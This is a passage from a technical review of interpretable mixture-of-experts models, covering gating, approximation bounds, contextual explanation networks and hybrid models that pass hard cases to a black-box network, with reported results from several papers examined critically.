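Networks with smooth activation functions mix their experts softly instead of dividing cleanly into separate ones. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes a ReLU as a hard choice between the outputs 0 and z. Weighting the two outputs by probabilities instead gives z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function that some networks use in place of ReLU. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which applies the spline view to interpretability, likewise concludes that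 smooth units need probabilities instead of on/off codes.

### Coefficients and "what if" questions

To see why soft mixing makes the experts' coefficients misleading, take y = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x) with linear experts fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. By the product rule, the effect of a small change in the inputs is

∇y = Σⱼ gⱼ wⱼ + Σⱼ fⱼ ∇gⱼ

The sum on the left is the weighted average of the experts' coefficients, which is what a reader would expect. The sum on the right arises because the change in x also shifts the gate's weights. If the gate computes linear scores vⱼ·x + cⱼ and turns them into weights with exponentials in the usual way, this extra sum equals

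Σⱼ gⱼ (fⱼ − y) vⱼ

The gate's weights change with the input, which adds a term to the model's slope. Each expert contributes to this term in proportion to the difference between its output and the blend, so the term is zero if the experts agree or if one of them has all the weight. In the smooth version of |x|, the slope at x = 1 is 1.18, of which 0.76 comes from the averaged coefficients and 0.42 from the change in the gate's weights.

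Averaging the experts' slopes can even give the wrong sign for the slope of the mixture. The smooth unit z/(1 + e^(−z)) mixes one expert with slope 0 and one with slope 1. Every average of these slopes lies between 0 and 1, but the unit's slope at z = −2 is −0.09. Someone who looked only at the experts would wrongly conclude that raising z never lowers the output.

Under hard routing the gate's weights are constant inside a region, so the extra sum is zero and the selected expert's coefficients are exact. But those coefficients may not predict the effect of a change that crosses into another region. Suppose a mixture prices flats under 60 square metres at 50,000 plus 2,000 per square metre, and all other flats at 30,000 plus 2,100 per square metre. It values a flat of 59 square metres at 168,000. One more square metre would add 2,000 under the same formula, but a flat of 60 square metres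 falls under the second formula, which gives 156,000. The price drops by 12,000 even though both formulas increase with area.

ReLU networks can't jump like this, because a unit's weighted sum is zero at the point where it switches. So if an input has a negative coefficient in every region, raising that input always lowers the prediction. This isn't guaranteed for a mixture of separately fitted formulas, or for a ReLU network after someone has merged its regions and refitted the formulas.

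A person also can't tell from the selected expert alone whether the input is near a boundary. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that a hard choice discards all information about its confidence, which depends on the distance to the boundary. Whether a person can recover that distance depends on the kind of gate.

### Gates that people can read

With a linear gate, calculating the distance to the boundary takes one subtraction and one division. In the printed electricity model, when all three readings are 1 and the past errors are zero, Expert 1's score leads by 0.72. The lead shrinks by 0.82 for each unit that x₃ falls, so Expert 1's coefficients are exact until x₃ drops to about 0.12, if nothing else changes. With more experts, one repeats the calculation for each other expert and takes the nearest boundary.

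A linear gate's regions also have a simple shape. If the gate sends two inputs to the same expert, it sends every input on the straight line between them to that expert, so a few tested cases can show which expert handles many others. But accuracy is lower where the true regions are less simple, as with store sales.

The two-input gate of Brüggenjürgen and colleagues fits on one chart, and changing any of the other inputs cannot change which expert is used. In a mixture of linear experts with such a gate, the coefficient on each of those other inputs would therefore give the exact effect of changing that input by any amount.

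A small decision tree can also serve as the gate. A person can then see how far each reading is from its threshold, and inputs that the tree never tests can't affect the routing. But diagonal boundaries again require a large tree, and each extra leaf needs either another expert or a note that it shares one.

*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a gate that falls between a linear gate and an ordinary neural one in complexity. It has many layers of units, but each unit turns on or off according to a single linear test of the original inputs. A path through the network takes one unit from each layer and is active when all its units are on, so a person can write down the exact condition for any path. Four hidden layers of 40 units each require 160 tests but define 2.56 million paths, and many of these can be active for the same input.

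Brüggenjürgen and colleagues consider ordinary neural gates unsuitable for interpretable models, but Ismail and colleagues accept them for what they call local interpretability, where one readable formula covers each cluster of the data. Ismail and colleagues suggest using post hoc methods to find which inputs matter for the gate's choices. They recommend the fully readable version where regulation requires knowing the exact relation between inputs and outputs, such as in criminal justice.

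Explaining the gate post hoc leaves its accuracy intact, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the gate works. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, tested for this problem in LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model, usually linear, to a black box's outputs around one input. They trained neural networks on clean images and film reviews, then had LIME explain the predictions using features to which they had added noise. LIME's formulas matched the networks' answers almost perfectly even when the features were close to pure noise. A neural gate is also a classifier, with the experts as its classes, so a post hoc explanation could likewise reproduce the gate's choices without showing how it makes them.

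### Contextual Explanation Networks

The main proposal of Al-Shedivat and colleagues is a system that gives the gate and the experts different inputs. A neural network, the encoder, reads a context c, such as a satellite image. The experts are linear models that read a separate set of attributes x, such as survey answers. The encoder assigns a weight αₖ(c) to each linear model in a shared set, and the system combines their coefficients θₖ into one model:

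θ(c) = Σₖ αₖ(c) θₖ

It then applies θ(c) to x. Because it averages the coefficients first, each prediction comes from a single linear formula. A standard mixture of experts would instead average the models' predicted probabilities.

Because the weights depend on c and not on x, the extra sum in the gradient disappears when x changes and c stays the same. The coefficients in θ(c) are then exact, even though the encoder mixes several models. This works only if x can change without changing c. A household's water supply could improve while the satellite image stays the same. For film reviews, however, the context was the full text and the attributes were the review's topics, which can't change unless the text does.

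Al-Shedivat and colleagues classified clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. They trained on 500 clusters and tested on 142, using satellite images as context and 65 survey variables as attributes.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on image features | 62.5% | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression on survey variables | 75.7% | 0.822 |
| Neural network on both | 77.4% | 0.787 |
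| Standard mixture of experts | 77.9% | 0.854 |
| Contextual explanation network | 81.5% | 0.842 |

The lead over logistic regression on the survey variables is about eight of the 142 test clusters. The encoder had 16 models to choose from but in practice used two, one mostly for urban areas and the other mostly for rural ones. The two models give quite different weights to facts such as walls of unburnt brick or a reliable source of water. How the encoder uses the images remains opaque, but its rough division between urban and rural areas is one that people already use.

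Al-Shedivat and colleagues also recognised that their design can fail in the same way as the ten digit experts. If the context alone is enough to predict the answer, a powerful encoder may learn to select one formula whenever the answer is "poor" and another whenever it is "not poor". The encoder's selection then determines the answer, and the formula only outputs it. They produced this failure on an artificial dataset with two classes. Each of the two linear models handled points from only one class, so neither learned to separate the classes.

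The remedy is an extra term in the training objective that rewards a high conditional entropy H(Y | θ), which measures how uncertain the answer Y remains once we know which formula the encoder selected. If the system predicts well even though this choice leaves the answer uncertain, the formula itself must contribute to the prediction. With this term, both models in the artificial example separated the classes within their own contexts.

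For Uganda, the team estimated the entropy at 77% for one model and 72% for the other, and treated these high values as a reason to trust the formulas. But on a scale where 100% means that both answers are equally likely, 77% corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22, and 72% to a split of 80 to 20. Someone who knew only which model the encoder had picked could guess that model's more common answer and be right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the whole system. How much the encoder contributes to that accuracy depends on how common poverty is in the sample. Either way, the entropy figures are weak evidence that the survey formulas add much.

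The paper's theorem doesn't help here. It guarantees that the formulas add at least (δ − 1)/log|𝒴| − ε to the accuracy, where δ is a lower bound on the conditional entropy, |𝒴| is the number of possible answers and ε is the error rate. With two possible answers and entropy in bits, δ can't exceed 1, so the guaranteed gain is never above zero. With ten answers, as with digits, it could reach 0.70.

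In the team's tests on digits, a single linear model on shrunken images had an error of 8.0%, a convolutional network 0.75%, and a contextual explanation network with linear models on the same shrunken images 0.76%. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the errors were 60.1%, 9.4% and 9.6%. The single linear model and the network's linear models have the same form and inputs, so the improvement comes from the encoder choosing a different linear model for each image. The system's output still depends on the linear models' inputs. When the team added noise to those inputs, the error rose, whereas ten experts with fixed outputs would have been unaffected.

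### Uses for an exact formula behind an opaque gate

Defenders of neural gates can reply that an exact formula for each case is still worth having. Al-Shedivat's team stress that their formulas, unlike LIME's, produce the predictions. Sudjianto and colleagues argue that such formulas are useful in lending, where banks have to check that a model agrees with what they know about credit. They trained a network with ten hidden units to predict defaults on home loans and found 62 formulas in it. Merging reduced these to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The original network still decides which formula applies to each loan.

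A loan officer can learn a good deal from the three formulas. For example, the most important input for borrowers with poor credit is whether they are currently behind on payments. But 90% of the training loans in that group ended in default, so being assigned to the group already largely predicts the outcome. The gate may also be unnecessary. When Sudjianto and colleagues applied the largest group's formula to all the training loans, its AUC was 0.854, compared with 0.853 for the three formulas and the gate together.

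The defence holds for examining a decision the model has already made. The formula shows how much each input contributed, and a specialist can object to a coefficient with the wrong sign without knowing anything about the gate. To answer a single "what if" question, one can rerun the whole model on the changed input, which accounts for any change of expert.

Some guarantees also hold however the gate behaves. If every expert stays within a limit for all permitted inputs, so does the mixture. In the printed electricity model, with readings between −1 and 1, Expert 1's forecast can't exceed 0.049 + 0.29 + 1.17, or about 1.51, and Expert 2's can't exceed 1.44. So the model can't forecast more than about 1.51, even if a neural network replaces its linear gate. Engineers could use the same reasoning to cap the force that a robot's controller applies.

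Exact formulas are much less useful for Filan's purpose, predicting how a model will treat new cases, because the gate might send a new case to any expert. They also can't show that an input has no influence. If a lender's formulas all leave out the applicant's neighbourhood but the neural gate receives it, two applicants who differ only in their address can get different formulas and different decisions. An auditor who read every formula would not see that the neighbourhood can affect the decision.

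## Capacity: how many simple pieces a function needs

A designer who wants to avoid an opaque gate can keep the gate linear and add more experts. *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* (Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan, 2016) proves that, with enough experts, mixtures of linear experts with a linear gate can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. The function doesn't have to be smooth, and the region can have any shape. But the theorem doesn't limit how many experts this may take.

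The proof sets every slope to zero, so the result holds even when each expert outputs a constant and only the gate varies with the input. Nguyen and colleagues then show that the sum or product of two such mixtures is another mixture of the same kind, which lets them apply the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Each sum or product multiplies the numbers of experts, so combining three mixtures of 10 experts takes 1,000 experts.

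The theorem covers soft mixing, but hard routing can approximate the same functions. A continuous function changes very little across a small enough box, so one constant per box is enough. A linear gate can produce a grid of equal boxes by scoring the expert for the box centred at c as 2c·x − ‖c‖². The expert whose centre is nearest to x then gets the highest score.

### How fast the error falls

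*An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (2017) points out that the theorem does not give the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of experts grows. Proofs of such a rate apply to narrower classes of functions.

In 1998 Zeevi, Meir and Maiorov, in *Error Bounds for Functional Approximation and Estimation Using Mixtures of Experts*, proved such a rate for functions that have r derivatives of limited average size. With n experts and d inputs, the best mixture has an average error of at most

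c / n^(r/d)

where c doesn't depend on n. Jiang and Tanner, in *On the Approximation Rate of Hierarchical Mixtures-of-Experts for Generalized Linear Models*, found the same rate for functions with two bounded derivatives, using a tree of gates with no more layers than there are inputs. Jiang and Tanner, in *Hierarchical Mixtures-of-Experts for Generalized Linear Models*, showed that a single layer of experts achieves a matching rate for probability distributions.

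The number of inputs, d, is in the exponent of the error bound. For a function with two derivatives, cutting the bound to a quarter takes 2^d times as many experts, which is twice as many for one input, 1,024 times as many for ten, and about a billion times as many for the 30 inputs of the store-sales data. These are upper bounds on the error, so a particular function may need far fewer experts. Zeevi and colleagues only conjecture that their rate is the best possible. They also discuss a result by the statistician Andrew Barron in which the error of a neural network falls as n^(−1/2), however many inputs there are. His result covers a more limited class of functions, and its constant can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

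A mixture that achieves the rate of Zeevi and colleagues may also be hard to interpret. Their experts are constants too, and the proof allows them to grow exponentially with the number of experts. A prediction of 3 could then be a blend of huge positive and negative numbers that mean nothing individually. Zeevi and colleagues expect that other techniques would give much smaller constants.

### A sum of ten squares

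The following example is not from any of these papers. Suppose we want to approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, using straight lines. On an interval of length h, the line that joins the ends of the curve is too high by h²/4 in the middle. Lowering it by half that amount gives the best line, with a maximum error of h²/8. Four intervals of length 0.25 each have a maximum error of about 0.008, so four linear experts are enough.

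Now take ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the function x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀². If we divide the inputs into boxes with sides of length h, the errors in the ten directions add up, and the best linear formula in each box is off by 10h²/8. To stay within 0.01, h can be at most 0.089, which requires 12 intervals per input. The number of boxes is

12¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰

and each needs its own expert with 11 coefficients. Someone who read one expert per second without stopping would need almost 2,000 years.

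Better-shaped regions would reduce the number of experts, but any mixture of linear experts with hard routing and a linear gate would still need at least 120 million to stay within 0.01 of this function. A linear gate's regions are convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points), so a linear expert can be that accurate only if no two points in its region are more than 0.283 apart. The largest region that meets this limit is a ball, which in ten dimensions fills about 8 billionths of the volume of all possible inputs.

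An additive model, which sums one curve per input, needs only ten curves. With 12 straight segments per curve, the model has 120 segments, and a person can read it from ten small charts. The function is simple, but dividing its inputs into regions is a bad way to describe it.

For other functions, the additive model is a poor choice. Two linear experts and a linear gate reproduce |x₁ + x₂| exactly. This function equals 2 when both inputs are 1 or both are −1, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is −1. In any additive model, the predictions for the two matching pairs add up to the same total as those for the two mixed pairs. The true totals are 4 and 0, so the model must be off by at least 1 at one or more of the four points. Always predicting 1 would do no worse at these points. How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends heavily on whether its form suits the function.

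### Enough data for every expert

Each additional expert also leaves less training data for the others. Dar (2025), in *Mixture of Many Zero-Compute Experts*, analyses this for constant experts with hard routing and regions fixed in advance. With m experts, d inputs and n training examples, the squared error has three parts:

- noise in the answers, which no model can predict;
- an approximation error of order d/m^(2/d), because a constant can't follow the function inside its region;
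- an estimation error of order m/n, because each expert learns its constant from only some of the examples.

Adding experts lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. If both are as large as these bounds allow, the total error at the best m shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)). Halving this error then takes 2.8 times as much data with one input and 64 times as much with ten.

For functions of one input, Dar also calculates where the boundaries should go. Regions should be narrower where the function is steep and data are plentiful. The number of regions per unit of x should be proportional to the cube root of p(x)β′(x)², where p is the density of the data and β′ is the function's slope. On an artificial wave, the error formula matched the measured error with about 14 or more experts. Placing the boundaries well lowers the error for a given number of experts m, but the approximation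 error still falls only as 1/m², as with equal intervals.

Ismail and colleagues also saw a limit on store sales, where the error rose again beyond about 40 linear experts.

### When training doesn't find the right experts

Training may not find a small set of linear experts that solves a problem perfectly, even if one exists. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial classification problem. Every example contains two signals about its label, one correct and one random, and a tag that identifies the correct one.

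More exactly, the examples fall into K clusters. Cluster k has a label vector vₖ and a tag vector cₖ, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. An example from cluster k with label y (1 or −1) is a shuffled set of patches:

- the true signal, yαvₖ;
- the tag, βcₖ;
- a misleading signal, εγvⱼ, which uses the label vector of another cluster j and a random sign ε;
- patches of random noise.

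The positive numbers α, β and γ set the strengths. A mixture can solve this with one linear expert per cluster that uses the sign of vₖ and a linear gate that uses the tag.

Chen and colleagues proved that a single model fails if it scores each patch with the same function f and adds up the scores, as their two-layer convolutional networks do. Take clusters 1 and 2, with all strengths equal to 1 and no noise patches. To classify these four examples correctly, f has to satisfy

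f(v₁) + f(−v₂) + f(c₁) > 0

f(v₁) + f(−v₂) + f(c₂) < 0

f(−v₁) + f(v₂) + f(c₁) < 0

f(−v₁) + f(v₂) + f(c₂) > 0

The top two lines imply that f(c₁) is greater than f(c₂), and the bottom two imply the opposite, so at least one of the four examples must be wrong. The two signals conflict like this in half the data, so the error rate is at least a quarter of a half, or 12.5%, whatever the size of the network. The general proof requires the true and misleading signals to have the same distribution of strengths. The model fails because it can't let one part of the input change the meaning of another, which is also why an additive model can't represent |x₁ + x₂|.

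They also proved that a mixture of non-linear experts succeeds. Each expert is a small network that cubes its weighted sums, and the gate is linear and picks one expert for each example. Trained by gradient descent from a random start, with enough data and slightly more experts than clusters, the mixture almost certainly reaches a test error near zero. At first the gate sends examples to experts almost at random. Each expert starts closer to one cluster's label vector than to the others and soon becomes good at that cluster. The gate then learns from the tags which expert to use.

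There is no such proof for linear experts, only measurements. Chen and colleagues used four clusters, 16,000 training examples and eight experts. The table gives the percentage of test examples each model classified correctly.

| Misleading signal | Random noise | One linear model | One non-linear network | Linear experts | Non-linear experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often stronger than the true one | Low | 68.7 | 79.5 | 93.0 | 99.5 |
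| Often stronger than the true one | High | 60.6 | 72.3 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Same strength range | Low | 74.8 | 72.7 | 95.9 | 99.99 |
| Same strength range | High | 74.6 | 68.6 | 93.3 | 98.9 |

Linear experts did far better than any single model, but they didn't specialize by cluster. Chen and colleagues measured how mixed each expert's examples were, on a scale from 0 (all from one cluster) to 1.39 (equally from all four). Under the conditions in the top row, the linear experts scored 1.30 and the non-linear experts 0.10. In one run with linear experts, the expert that received the most examples got between 1,480 and 1,976 from each of the four clusters.

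This hurts interpretation as well as accuracy. Someone reading the formulas of those linear experts would look for a type of example that each one handles, and would not find the types that exist. The paper's plots also show that the gate often responded more strongly to the label vectors than to the tags, so it seems to have helped determine the answer, although it was meant to identify the cluster.

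Penalizing uneven use of the experts did not solve the problem, since it changed the linear mixture's accuracy by less than one percentage point in every condition. But Chen and colleagues trained the linear experts with only one kind of gradient method, and they note that more sophisticated algorithms can learn this kind of data with linear classifiers. The failure therefore shows a weakness of that training method rather than a limit on what linear experts can represent.

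Chen and colleagues also tested mixtures of full neural networks, but not of linear experts, on photographs. When the task was to recognise ten kinds of object, a gated mixture of four networks did no better than a single network (95.3% against 95.5% with the strongest type of network). When the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated, where the kinds of object form natural clusters, the mixture scored 92.6% and the single network 88.2%. So mixing helped when the data had clusters to divide, which supports the premise that a problem must split into regions.

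Most later theory concerns neural experts. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the question from classification to regression. In their problem, each cluster has its own task plus a share of a common task, and the shares cancel out across clusters. They proved that a single network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of networks separates them and learns each part. They mention a 2024 analysis of linear experts, but it covers linear regression on a sequence of tasks. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* comes closer to the missing proof, but it covers only well-separated centres.

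### Three ways to buy accuracy

If a mixture of linear experts isn't accurate enough, its designer can add experts, make the experts more powerful, or make the gate more powerful. Each option weakens a different premise of the argument that the model is transparent.

The more experts a model has, the less plausible it is that people can read them all. The sum of ten squares is an extreme case, requiring at least 120 million experts.

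More powerful experts are harder to read individually. A single expert whose formula can include squares and products reproduces the sum of squares exactly, but a general formula of this kind has 66 coefficients for ten inputs, 45 of them for products of two different inputs. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, however, more powerful experts made the gate easier to understand, because each expert in use then handled essentially one cluster.

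With a powerful enough gate, 500 constant experts can also approximate the sum of squares. The sum lies between 0 and 10, so if the experts output 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 9.99, the nearest constant is always within 0.01 of it. Each expert is as simple as possible, but the gate has to calculate the sum of squares to choose one. As with the ten digit experts, the model is then interpretable only if people can read the gate.

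Wang and E (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, combine powerful experts with a powerful gate. They start from the common hypothesis that images, speech and text have far fewer independent directions of variation than inputs. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values don't look like photographs. For such data, they prove that the error of a mixture of small networks falls at a rate that depends on the number of directions, not the number of inputs. This avoids much of the explosion in the counting example. But the regions generally have curved boundaries, so Wang and E call non-linearity in the gate "critical". A linear gate needs another layer in front of it to separate such regions.

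They also show that stacking layers multiplies the number of pieces. With E experts in each layer, a number of layers proportional to L can represent functions with E^L pieces, so ten experts per layer can produce 100,000 pieces when L is 5. The number of experts stays small, but later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as their inputs, which weakens the premise that the inputs mean something to a person.

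### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says that a more readable model need not be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of previous arrests. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and criminal history, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts. She also argues that when many models are equally accurate, at least one is likely to be readable, a claim that Filan and Shah debated.

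The results for mixtures on structured data partly support her. The interpretable mixtures of Ismail and colleagues matched neural networks on their small tabular datasets. The mixtures of Chatterjee and colleagues performed nearly as well as a random forest on most real datasets. They fell furthest behind on sonar signals, which were the closest of the eight datasets to raw sensor data.

Store sales are a counterexample for linear experts, since the fully readable mixture did much worse than the neural network on this ordinary business data. But Rudin claims that some readable model will do well, not that every readable form will. Someone who tried only linear experts on the sum of squares would wrongly conclude that readable models are impractical, even though an additive model can show that function in ten charts. Ismail and colleagues did not report an additive model on store sales, so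 their result doesn't settle whether another readable form would have closed the gap.

The usual reply to Rudin is that her argument doesn't carry over to images, audio and text. A single pixel or sound measurement means little by itself, and its contribution depends on many others, so neither a short formula nor a set of separate curves suits the problem. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that a single linear model did far worse than a neural network on photographs, and Wu and colleagues found that short trees lost much of the network's accuracy on speech.

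For images, Rudin proposes designing a different kind of readable model. She points to networks that classify an image, such as a photograph of a bird, by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. She says these networks come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. A person can check the comparisons, but a neural network still computes the features being compared. The linear experts of Al-Shedivat and colleagues also depended on a neural network, which chose the formula for each image.

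## Mixtures that keep a neural network for the hard cases

In a fully readable mixture, readable experts must make the prediction for every input, including inputs that no simple formula handles well. A designer can instead use readable experts only for the inputs they handle well and leave the rest to a black box, such as a neural network. Coverage is the share of inputs for which readable experts make the prediction. It is 100% for a mixture of linear experts and zero for a neural network on its own.

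Keeping a neural network for the hard cases works best when the readable experts make most of their errors in one part of the data. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time on all kinds of input, while a set of rules is right 95% of the time on 70% of the inputs and 65% of the time on the other 30%. The rules alone are 86% accurate. If the network handles that 30%, the combined accuracy is 95%, and a person can still read how the system handles the other 70%.

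Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, describe two ways to control coverage. The designer can set a hard limit on the share of inputs that go to the black box, or can minimize

error rate + λ × (share of inputs sent to the black box)

where λ is the price of using the black box. If λ is 0.05, sending it another 100 inputs is worthwhile only if this prevents more than five errors. The penalty is often easier to compute with, but some of the best trade-offs between error and coverage can't be reached with any value of λ.

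### A network in reserve for store sales

Ismail and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in a hierarchical version of IME, which has two gates. The first gate chooses between a pretrained neural network and the group of readable experts. If it chooses the group, the second gate picks an expert. They separated the two decisions because a gate that chooses directly among the network and all the experts tends to favour the network. The penalty is αU, where U is the average weight that the network receives, so raising α moves more cases to the readable experts.

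They tested four versions on the Rossmann store-sales data.

| Readable experts | Gates | Coverage | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Linear | 18% | 453 ± 38 |
| Linear | Neural | 32% | 507 ± 12 |
| Soft trees | Linear | 40% | 487 ± 18 |
| Soft trees | Neural | 43% | 452 ± 14 |
| None (network alone) | None | 0% | 458 |

Ismail and colleagues write that the hierarchical design gives the best accuracy. The two best versions have lower errors than the network by only 4.4 and 5.8, about an eighth and two fifths of their reported spreads, and the paper gives no spread for the network itself. The results therefore suggest that these versions are about as accurate as the network, not that they are better. The other two versions have higher errors than the network by 29 and 49, which is more than their spreads.

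The gate seems to separate easy cases from hard ones. In the version with 43% coverage, a single soft tree had an error of 92 on the cases assigned to readable experts, compared with 121 for the network. On the remaining cases, the tree's error was 1,292 and the network's was 570. Those remaining cases account for about 97% of the network's total squared error. Many of the easy cases could be days when the shop was closed, since a closed shop sells nothing and one of the inputs records whether it is open. If so, the readable formulas mostly explain obvious predictions.

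In this comparison, the hierarchical model had an error of 519 on the cases it sent to the network, while the network alone had an error of 570 on the same cases. A fixed network would have made the same predictions both times, so the network may have kept learning while the gates and experts trained. If so, some of the accuracy comes from extra training rather than from the division of labour.

On the credit-score data, a hierarchical model sent only 0.2% of the cases to a network and had an error of 3.290, compared with 3.370 for the fully readable version and 3.324 for the network alone. So few cases probably don't explain the improvement over the readable version. To explain all of it, they would need a typical error of at least 16 points in that version, about five times the average. The experts may have trained better in that run.

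### Logic rules from a trained network

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start from an image classifier that has already been trained and replace it piece by piece. Their experts don't read pixels. They read concepts, which are features that people have names for, such as grey legs on a bird. The method, called "route, interpret, repeat", has five steps:

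1. Train a small model to detect each concept from the network's internal representation of an image. Drop any concept that it detects with a score below 70%.
2. Train an expert and a selector together. The selector is a neural network that reads the concepts and decides whether the expert should take the image. Training minimizes the expert's average loss on the images it takes, plus a penalty proportional to max(0, τ − coverage)², where τ is the coverage target. Without a target, the selector could keep only a handful of very easy images.
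3. For each image the expert takes, extract a logical rule that combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not".
4. Retrain the last layers of the original network on the images that the expert didn't take.
5. Treat the retrained network as the new black box and repeat from step 2 on those images. Stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%.

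The experts are small neural networks that learn an attention weight for each concept. To extract a rule, the method starts with the concepts that have the highest weights and adds others until the expert gives the same answer using only the selected concepts. The rule therefore only summarizes the expert's calculation.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species and 50 kinds of animal, on two collections of skin lesion images, and on chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs. The scores are accuracies for the bird and animal photographs and AUCs for the medical images. The last column gives the score of a single logic expert that classifies every image.

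| Task (type of original network) | Coverage | Original network | Experts, covered images only | Experts plus remaining network | One logic expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (convolutional) | 90% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Birds (transformer) | 95% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Animals (convolutional) | 91% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Animals (transformer) | 94% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
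| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 94% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | 98% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The complete system scores 0.02 to 0.05 below the original network on every task. In two rows of the results table, it also scores below the single logic expert, which covers all images. The mixture helps most on the SIIM-ISIC lesions, where it raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.82. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the original network's performance, but they compare the experts' score on the images the selectors chose with the network's score on all images.

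The images that no expert covers are the hardest ones, and Ghosh and colleagues report that the original network also classifies them poorly. This can't fully explain the result for animals with the transformer. The original network was wrong on about 1% of all the images, so even if all of those errors fell among the uncovered 6%, it would still have been right on about five in six of them. The scores in the table imply that the retrained network is right on only about half of the uncovered images. Sending them to the original network would probably work better.

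Different experts can use different rules to reach the same answer. For the bay-breasted warbler, a solid belly pattern appears only in Expert 1's rules, a multicoloured back only in Expert 2's and grey legs only in Expert 4's. Some rules are too long to be very useful. One expert for the convolutional bird classifier uses 105 of the 108 available concepts, and another uses about 80 to identify a rhinoceros auklet. With the transformer, about six concepts are enough to identify the same bird.

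The rules can also show that the original network relies on a misleading cue. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures whose background usually matched the type of bird. It recognised 96% of the waterbirds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land, and an extracted rule for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". They retrained the network with a method that removes background information and extracted new experts, which scored between 89% and 91% on both backgrounds.

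*Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) extends this approach to chest X-rays from a new source, such as a different type of scanner. It assumes the experts' rules stay roughly valid there, so the experts need only a little further training. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues also use several experts that take concepts as input, but theirs are linear formulas or formulas built from operations the user chooses.

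### Hybrids with a readable boundary

The selectors of Ghosh and colleagues are neural networks, so a person can't see why an image went to a particular expert or to none. In other methods, the readable model also determines where each input goes. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) proposed replacing part of a black box with a set of rules, and Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, added a linear version. Both methods need only the black box's predictions, so its owner can keep its workings secret.

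In the rule version, an input that satisfies a positive rule gets the answer "yes". An input that satisfies only negative rules gets "no", and one that satisfies neither kind goes to the black box. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty for the number of conditions in the rules, minus a reward for coverage.

The linear version computes one weighted sum of the inputs and compares it with two thresholds. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a score above 1.98 means "yes", a score below 0.70 means "no", and cases in between go to the black box. Training penalizes the gap between the thresholds, because a narrower gap leaves fewer cases for the black box. The income model covers 39% of people with an accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone.

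For the same task, two rules with nine conditions in total cover 71.6% of people, and the hybrid's accuracy is 85.0%. One rule predicts a low income for people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work fewer than 40 hours a week and aren't married to a civilian spouse. An ordinary decision tree with at most 30 leaves also reached 85.0% and covers everyone, so the hybrid's advantage here is its shorter readable part.

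The hybrid does better on data from a survey of young people's exposure to violence, where the task is to predict delinquency. Two rules with seven conditions cover 80% of the cases, and the hybrid's accuracy is 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone and at most 88.6% for the readable trees and rule models. The lead over the black box is only about two of the roughly 800 test cases, but the rules handled most cases without lowering accuracy. On two other datasets, about coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases.

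A hybrid can cover most inputs with rules that are easy to follow but give no reason to believe the prediction. One hybrid, which predicts whether readers will find an online review of a doctor useful, covers 64.9% of reviews with rules such as "contains 'age' and doesn't contain 'worth'". Its accuracy is 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found that the random search used to train earlier hybrids made it hard to reach a chosen coverage consistently. Their method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum coverage and finds a list of rules that is provably optimal on the training data. It can train the readable part before the black box, which then specializes in the remaining cases.

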